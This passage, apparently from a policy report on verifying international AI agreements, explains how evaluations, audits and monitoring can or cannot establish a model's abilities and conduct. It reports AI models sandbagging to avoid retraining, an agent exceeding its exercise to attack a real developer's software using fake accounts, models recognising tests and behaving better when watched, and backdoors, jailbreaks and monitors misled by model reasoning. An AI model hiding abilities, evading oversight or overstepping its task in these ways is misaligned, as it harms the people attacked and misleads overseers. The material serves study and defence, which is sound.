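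A pass is weaker evidence than an alarm. The operator may be honest, but it may also have recognised the questions or used the forbidden model too rarely for the test to detect it. Inspectors should give a pass very little weight when facing a covert adversary who can practise on the published tests in private.

Stolen weights are a more promising case, because the victim can supply the reference copy, the secret prompts and the training record. But a test of the weights or answers can begin only once someone has found the suspect model, so such tests are not enough on their own to verify that a developer has accounted for every copy of its own model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests strict security that other states could verify, such as never letting the weights leave a particular data centre.

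None of these methods works on a model that a state runs only internally. Inspectors can't query a military planning system that has no public interface, and they are unlikely to see enough of its output to analyse. They would need access to the data centre to check such a system.

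## What do evaluations and audits establish about behaviour?

Inspectors with full access to a data centre and good evidence that it runs the declared model still have to find out what that model can do. An evaluation measures this by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. An audit may also include examining the model's internals, reading the developer's documents and interviewing its staff. How much either can establish depends heavily on how the claim is worded in the agreement.

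| Claim | Example | What testing can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | It can break into a simulated company network | One genuine success proves it |
| The model scores below Y on test T | It solves fewer than 20 of 100 set problems | Running the test under agreed conditions settles it |
| The model cannot do X under any prompting | No instructions would get a working cyberattack out of it | One success disproves it, and failures only make it more likely |
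| The model will not do X in use | It never helps a customer attack a network | One lapse disproves it, and clean tests only make it more likely |

### What one success proves

In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The success proves that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, and the nine failures show only that it can't do so reliably. Inspectors could easily have missed this ability, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

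A model can also pass a test by exploiting a loophole, which doesn't show that it can do the task. AISI reported the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the record of a successful run before they count it.

A claim that a model scores below a threshold is also easy to settle, because it concerns one test under stated conditions. A treaty would have to specify those conditions in detail, including the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the method of scoring. When several countries' institutes jointly tested AI agents (models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line), AISI recalled a lesson from earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Even with the conditions fixed, a low score is reassuring only to the extent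 that performance on the test is linked to the danger.

Claims that a model cannot or will not do something are much harder to support, because they cover every input that anyone might give it. A single counterexample refutes them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber evaluation in which the agents under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident refutes any claim that these agents would never act this way. It gives little idea of how often they would do so in ordinary use, because AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

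### What a clean record still allows

The formula for sampling recorded outputs also works for tests of behaviour, with *p* now standing for the share of uses in which the model does the prohibited thing. To find the highest failure rate that *n* clean, independent tests leave open at 95 per cent confidence, set the chance of a clean record to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

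The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table's last column assumes 10 million uses a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | one in 10 million | 1 |

To show that the model fails no more than about once a day, inspectors would need 30 million tests without a failure, which is as many uses as the model gets in three days. Testing can therefore support a claim that failures are uncommon, but not that they never happen.

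The same calculation applies to ability. In CAISI and AISI's tests, Kimi K3 also attempted 41 tasks that each involved a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, this result would still be consistent with a success rate as high as about 7 per cent. At that rate, a state with a list of 1,000 such flaws might get about 70 working attacks from the model.

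### Where the bound breaks down

The formula requires independent tests. Suppose inspectors write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times. If the model responds the same way to every rewording of a question, the inspectors have only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The tests also have to resemble real use. If one request in 100,000 asks for help with a pathogen, a random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, so inspectors write pathogen questions for the test. If the model refuses 3,000 of these, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent of pathogen requests. At 10 million uses a day, 100 requests would be about pathogens, so the model would fail at most about once every ten days. This is a far tighter limit than random testing could establish.

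But this bound holds only for requests like the ones the inspectors wrote. If they wrote only in English and Chinese, for example, the safeguards could fail completely in another language that accounts for 2 per cent of requests. The model would then pass every test but fail twice a day in use, 20 times as often as the bound allows. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

Deliberate attacks are an even harder problem, because a failure rate describes a model on a particular mix of inputs, and an attacker can change the mix. If a model fails on one input in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss that input, but someone who finds it can use it every time and pass it on to others. Such inputs, known as jailbreaks, can work across many different requests. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates these universal jailbreaks against the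 best-defended systems. Even without one, a user can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

In an international agreement, the opponent may be the state that runs the model, which can write whatever instructions it likes and switch off safeguards that restrain the public. A recent test shows why this matters. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. By the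 formula above, its success rate under those conditions is probably at least 78 per cent.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. The paper cautions that the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. But testing without safeguards is the right approach for a treaty that limits what a state can do with its own models, because a promise that the model will refuse is useful mainly against misuse by private customers.

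### Why a low score is a floor

A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget that testers give it, and on whether they fine-tune it first. Elicitation is researchers' term for trying to bring out a model's full ability. If testers do it badly, the score understates what the model can do, so a low score establishes only a minimum for the model's ability.

Sometimes a model scores below its ability for mundane reasons. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test-run transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. A run that ends in either counts as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task.

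The computing budget has a large effect on evaluation results. A model works through a long task by generating tokens, and testers usually stop it after a fixed number. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compared results at different limits. It measured each model's 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. On a set of cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

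An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are likely to include the most dangerous ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million.

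Suppose a treaty forbids any model with a cyber horizon above four hours. Inspectors test a model with 2.5 million tokens per task, measure two hours and approve it. The state then runs the same model with 50 million tokens per task and gets a horizon of 14 hours. The weights are the same, so every hash would still match.

Inspectors could allow for this by setting a much lower threshold for the small budget, but they would have to keep adjusting it, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that horizons rose about 60 per cent more steeply when it measured them at the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. When AISI described this set of tasks a little earlier in the year, the longest was 12 hours, and some models were already succeeding on the longest tasks nearly every time, so the tasks couldn't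 show how much further those models' ability extended.

Extra computing doesn't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the computing budgets that testers typically use with larger ones on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
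| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On the medical test, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn against treating such a plateau as the model's true limit, because different tools or a different way of dividing the computing might still produce gains.

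Feedback also raised the models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. When they could submit repeated answers, their scores rose by 25.2 points if they were told whether an answer was right, and by 9.3 points if they weren't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically by seeing whether an attack works, so inspectors who withhold it may underestimate how useful the model would be to a real attacker.

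Performance in cybersecurity shows less sign of a plateau. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance kept rising with the token budget. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent.

AISI is now trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether a model still completes harder tasks as the budget grows. This would give inspectors a better lower bound on the model's capabilities, but not an upper one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced system's capabilities have been adequately elicited.

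Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. In October 2026 AISI reported on biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked as a safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. An agreement would do better to replace "cannot" with a narrower claim, for example that a skilled team failed to get a working attack from the model in four weeks with a stated set of tools, token budget and amount of fine-tuning. Inspectors can check that claim, and both sides can argue about whether the margin is wide enough.

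### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for much of the current debate about access, argues that auditors who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss problems that other methods would reveal. It distinguishes several kinds of access, each of which exposes something that a prover would like to protect.

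| Access | What inspectors can do with it | What the prover risks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Set tasks, and look for prompts that get past safeguards | Revealing how capable the model is |
| Some internal values (grey-box) | Use the probabilities of tokens to guide attacks and reduce noise in the results | Giving clues to the model's size and design |
| Weights and internals (white-box) | Calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, fine-tune the model and study its workings | Theft of the weights |
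| Documents, data and staff (outside-the-box) | Look for test answers in the training data, read internal test results and ask what the developer left untested | Exposure of trade secrets and security arrangements |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls queries the minimum for an informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the system being audited. A model could behave quite differently from how its documents describe it.

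With access to a model's weights, inspectors can search for failures far more efficiently than by guessing. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to find inputs that break the safeguards. They can also fine-tune a copy to see whether the model has a hidden dangerous ability. Finding no problems with these methods justifies more confidence than finding none with ordinary questions, but inspectors could still have missed something.

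Documents and staff can provide evidence that questioning the declared model cannot. An employee might know, for example, that managers asked for a deliberately weak test or that a stronger model exists in another building. Some companies have resisted giving outsiders access to their systems. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

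When they wrote, outside audits of the leading private models had, as far as was publicly known, relied on queries and a little documentation. Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that some outside testers had begun to see models' written reasoning and to get more time. But testers were still often restricted to queries, given information they couldn't verify, and allowed days instead of weeks to work. For example, AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

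Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in abilities could require full access to its internals and comprehensive information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not specify what that means.

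Government evaluators also face practical limits. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, and CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels by the confidence they can give. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the second, auditors would get more confidential information and depend less on the company's own statements. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This is a serious problem for a treaty, because inspectors have to assume that a state may try to deceive them, whereas today's audits mostly examine companies that volunteered.

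Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their models and the surrounding software so often. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one no longer holds. In a treaty, the most basic assumption would be that the state is still running the model the auditors examined.

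### Can inspectors look inside the model instead?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If they succeeded completely, inspectors could identify a model's abilities and intentions from its weights without testing every input. Casper and colleagues list stronger assurance about a model's knowledge and abilities as one benefit of access to its internals.

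One method uses a probe, a small classifier that inspectors train on a model's internal values. If a model answers questions about dangerous chemistry wrongly, but a probe can recover the right answers from those values, the model probably contains more knowledge than its answers show. Inspectors would then have good reason to test further with different prompts or fine-tuning.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The knowledge might be in a form the probe can't detect, or the inspectors might have looked in the wrong part of the model. A developer who knew which probes the inspectors would use could also train the model to defeat them. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the model can use its knowledge over a task of several hundred steps.

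Interpretability can therefore help inspectors decide where to look, and it can help support a claim that a model can do something. It can't yet support a claim that a model cannot or will not do something unless inspectors also do extensive ordinary testing. It also requires more access to the model's internals than outside auditors usually get, even from cooperative companies.

### Secrets on both sides

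The prover wants to keep its weights secret, and the verifier has equally good reasons to keep its tests secret. A developer who sees the questions in advance can adjust the model's answers to them without changing the rest of its behaviour. The questions themselves may also be dangerous. A good test of biological weapons knowledge shows what the verifier's experts know, and a cyber test could reveal software flaws that the verifier's intelligence agencies would like to use.

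But someone has to run the model on the questions. If the verifier ran the test on its own machines, it would have the model's weights. If the prover ran the test, it would see the questions and could prepare its next model for them. Once a question has appeared on a machine the prover controls, the verifier has to assume it's no longer secret. Replacing it can take months. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy.

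Restricting inspectors to queries doesn't fully protect the prover either. Charnock and colleagues point out that if the answers come with token probabilities, testers can use them to work out details such as the model's size. The test result may also be sensitive, because a state may not want its rival to know how good its models are at breaking into networks.

Casper and colleagues suggest *de facto* white-box access, in which auditors can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues mention safeguards that other industries already use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts with limited permissions. These would suit a company that fears leaks from an outside auditor it has chosen, but two rival states would need a way to run the tests confidentially on equipment they both trust.

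*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of an "evaluations bot", an AI system that two countries would build together and trust to test and fine-tune each other's models. Neither side's staff would have to see the other's secrets, but each country would then need convincing evidence about the bot's behaviour.

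## Can a model pass its tests and behave differently in use?

A model can behave worse in use than it did in testing, even if inspectors have confirmed its identity by matching its hash to the registered one and reproducing every output they re-ran. Some of the difference will be ordinary sampling error. The bigger worry for a treaty is a model whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is testing it.

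A model can do this because its developer trained it to hide an ability, or to do something harmful only when it receives a secret signal. A model may also underperform without any such training, or recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Help Net Security compares such models to malware that stays inactive on an isolated test machine and activates on a real target. A state that plants a secret signal is cheating, but if its model recognises tests without being trained to, the state may be as badly misled as the inspectors.

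### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model do what an attacker wants on certain inputs, known as triggers, and behave normally on all others. The simplest trigger is an unusual word, which a defender can block after discovering it. But the rule can also depend on a writing style or a statistical pattern across many words, in which case the attacker can produce a new trigger each time the defender blocks one.

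A state could train a model to fail at designing viruses unless the request contains a trigger, then submit that model for testing. The backdoor would be part of the registered weights, so hashes, attestation and recomputation would all correctly confirm that the tested model was running.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved two results about how well a developer can hide a backdoor. One applies to any machine learning model, but only when inspectors can do no more than send it inputs. It relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model answers exactly as the original would unless the input contains a valid signature. To see any difference, an inspector would have to forge a signature, which no feasible number of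 queries would make possible if the signature scheme is secure.

The other result holds even against inspectors who have the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to certain algorithms that train a classifier on randomly chosen features of the data. The developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier. Their proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Developers train large language models differently, so the proof doesn't cover them. Still, it means inspectors can't assume that access to the weights will always expose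 a backdoor.

Later work is more encouraging about data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors in which an attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the harmful response. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule from them. A defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule about equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

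Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. With the harder rule, both stayed at chance.

The result offers limited help to treaty inspectors. They would need examples of triggers, which they are unlikely to have if they don't yet suspect a backdoor, and reconstructing a rule is a different task from noticing that one exists. The proof also covers only rules that enter the model through the labels on its training data. A state that controls all of the training could write a rule directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

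Kaneko's argument is more useful against outsiders who slip poisoned examples into a developer's data. That threat matters too, because a state could unknowingly submit a model that someone else has tampered with. Work in 2025 by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

Registration gives a state some reason to avoid backdoors. If an employee later reveals the trigger, inspectors can try it on the registered model, and a harmful response would prove that the backdoor was there when the model was tested. The state would have to trust everyone who knew about the backdoor to stay silent for as long as the weights existed.

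### Sandbagging

The first clear demonstrations of sandbagging in language models came in 2024. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while still performing well on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge until the user supplied a password. Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) reported underperformance that the researchers had not asked for. Some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the ability.

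Inspectors who can fine-tune a model have a fairly good way to uncover its hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) found that training on a few high-quality worked examples was often enough to bring out an ability that a model had been trained to show only when given a password. Training was less reliable without good examples. That could be a problem with the most advanced models, since inspectors may be unable to write correct solutions to tasks that no human expert can do.

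In December 2025 AISI published the results of an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Its success depended partly on its access to the models:

- **Queries only.** These methods failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one.
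- **Internal values.** Probes looked more promising at first, but simple versions were also easy to mislead.
- **Fine-tuning.** A single correct example of the task consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That last difficulty matters less for a limit on abilities than for an accusation of cheating. If a treaty forbids any model that scores above a threshold, inspectors can fine-tune a copy, test it again and use the higher score, without deciding whether the first score was low on purpose. They would still have to agree with the state on how much fine-tuning is fair, because enough fine-tuning might teach the model something new.

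There is much less evidence that current models do this unprompted in realistic work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of whether four frontier models would try to sabotage research, and found no confirmed attempts. Two of the models often refused the tasks, though testers can at least see refusals in the transcripts.

### Recognising the test

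A test environment can contain many clues to its purpose. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform and took some steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Test results can be wrong in either direction, depending on what a model infers about its surroundings. If it infers that the people and computers around it are simulated, it may act more recklessly because nobody can be harmed, and the test would overstate the danger. If it infers that someone is testing its conduct, it may act more carefully, and the test would understate the danger.

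AISI's cyber incident of July 2026 is the best-documented example of the first error. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that others will install. It submitted the code to a real developer's project and set up fake accounts to press for its approval. It had described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise.

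In October AISI published a study of how alignment failures contributed to the incident. AISI (2026) uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. For the full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers replayed the attack with a simulated internet. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary. Before letting Mythos 5 continue, the researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

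After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Inspectors who only asked Mythos 5 for its judgement would therefore have been reassured. The gap between its answers and its actions doesn't have to mean that it planned to deceive them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to keep the model within its limits may carry over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this.

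### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
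|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
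| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which sounds more reassuring.

But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack, so the researchers couldn't say with confidence whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's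 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

Some arithmetic shows how much awareness it would take to explain the whole improvement. Let *r* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, and suppose that it never attacks in those runs. If it attacks in a share *u* of the others, the measured attack rate is

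(1 − *r*)*u*.

Mythos 5.1 attacked in one run out of 300. If it were as dangerous as Mythos 5 when unaware of a test, *u* would be at least 60 per cent, and it would have to recognise about 99.5 per cent of the tests to attack so rarely. If it recognised only half, *u* would be about 0.7 per cent, far lower than for Mythos 5. Awareness could therefore explain the entire fall only if the model recognised almost every test. Inspectors can't rule that out from the written reasoning alone, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

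GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent attack rate, by contrast, may be higher than it would be on the real internet, because its reasoning often included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. Such statements appeared in 89 per cent of Astra's runs, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models.

Inspectors still shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model treated it as harmless. OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also treated a real person as part of an exercise, partly for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the developer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour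 as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For a treaty, a failed test of conduct is therefore much more informative than a passed one.

### What tests can't rule out

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, sets out the general problem mathematically, using a safe model and an unsafe one that give identical outputs except on trigger inputs, where the unsafe model does harm. Besides a planted signal, a trigger could be any condition that is rare in tests and common in use, such as snow for a self-driving car that its developers tested mostly in good weather.

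Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ the share of triggers in real use, and *L* the extra harm that the unsafe model does on each one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' risks in use then differ by at least δ*L*. If an inspector runs *m* random tests, the probability that none of them contains a trigger is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>. In that case the inspector has seen exactly the same behaviour from both models and has to give both the same estimate of risk, so the estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on one of the two models is at least

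(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs but a tenth of the inputs in use, and that *L* is 1. After 3,000 tests, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that the inspector has seen no trigger. The expected error is at least 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent after a clean record, and an inspector who took that record at face value would miss a model that does harm in a tenth of its uses.

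Inspectors can choose each question based on earlier answers instead of testing at random. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, because each new question still has only a probability ε of hitting one. This part of the argument is weaker than it may appear, because triggers scattered that way would, on average, be as rare in use as in the tests. The error it guarantees is therefore only on the order of ε, or about one in a million in the example.

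Triggers can be rare in tests and common in use, even with a clever inspector, only if someone can produce them on demand. In the strongest version of the proof, the operator therefore has a secret, called a trapdoor, that lets it reverse a calculation nobody else can reverse. The operator can then make every input in use a trigger, while inspectors who can only query the model have almost no chance of finding one. Assuming the operator has such a secret is realistic in a treaty, because the operator may be the state under inspection.

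The proof also assumes that functions with this property exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that inspectors can't run the calculation forwards themselves. If they could extract it from the weights, they could easily construct triggers, so this backdoor depends on denying them access to the weights. The signature-based backdoor is harder to activate even with the weights, because someone who finds the checking mechanism still can't forge a signature. Finding the mechanism would still be enough to show that something was wrong.

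Srivastava constructs worst cases and acknowledges that typical models may not behave like them. But a covert adversary could build a worst case on purpose. The parties to a treaty therefore can't treat a clean black-box test as an upper limit on risk unless they have some other reason to believe that the model will behave similarly in use.

### Access to the model's internals

One option is to let inspectors examine the model itself. Fine-tuning it works well for revealing hidden abilities but is less useful for finding a backdoor that changes its behaviour, because inspectors may not know which behaviour to look for. Such a backdoor could, for example, make the model ignore a rule about human approval.

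Written reasoning also helps. AISI had access to the full reasoning of every model in its study, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it. They also warn that the reasoning comes from the model under investigation and is hard to verify. Inspectors with the weights could go further. They could look for the internal pattern that accompanies the model's suspicion that it is being tested, suppress it and rerun the test. If the model then behaved worse, that would be evidence that awareness of the test had improved its score. Unchanged behavior would be harder to interpret, because the inspectors might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

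### Tests made from real traffic

Inspectors could also draw their tests from requests that the model has received in use, so that triggers are as common in the tests as in use. If a tenth of real requests set off harmful behaviour, 29 randomly chosen requests give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Such tests should also be harder for the model to recognise, since the inputs are real.

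A single question is easy to replay, but an agent's work is much harder because the agent sends commands to other computers and acts on the replies, which testers have to simulate convincingly. This has become difficult. GPT-6 Astra frequently remarked on fabricated results, so AISI left it out of its main replay of the incident. AISI is working on more realistic simulations.

Past traffic also can't contain a trigger that nobody has used yet. A state could save one for a crisis, and its model would behave normally on every request recorded until then. Rival states may also keep the requests secret from each other, particularly those from a military or intelligence service.

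### Monitoring after release

If tests can't establish how a model will behave, inspectors can monitor it in use. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that verification can't be a one-off certificate, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed by the rival states.

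Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

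Reviewing logs on this scale is therefore feasible, at least for a developer that has all the records and wants to find the problem. Treaty inspectors would need complete records, a secure room to read them in, and a monitor that isn't misled by a model's explanations. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that checks actions against fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting outside systems, would be less vulnerable to this, but it would miss misconduct that the rules didn't cover.

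Monitoring also finds a violation only after it has begun. That may be soon enough to stop a disinformation campaign that runs for months, but a state that saves its trigger for the first day of a war needs the model to misbehave only once.

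## How can a test result be tied to the model in use?

A sound test and good evidence of identity are useful together only if they concern the same model. Outsiders usually can't make that connection today. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, points out that an outside evaluator has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one a company serves. In the opening example, the two states could make the connection in four steps:

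1. The state publishes a commitment, *C*, to the model it wants to deploy.
2. Inspectors run the agreed test on a model that matches *C*.
3. A machine that both sides trust signs a statement joining *C*, a hash of the test and the score.
4. Three months later, the state shows that the model handling requests also matches *C*.

The hash of the test prevents either side from later claiming that the model took a harder or easier one. The hard part is doing all this without showing the weights to the inspectors or the questions to the state.

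### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working version of this chain, built with trusted execution environments (TEEs). The developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the chip's maker. Someone with physical access to the chip may also be able to forge its signature.

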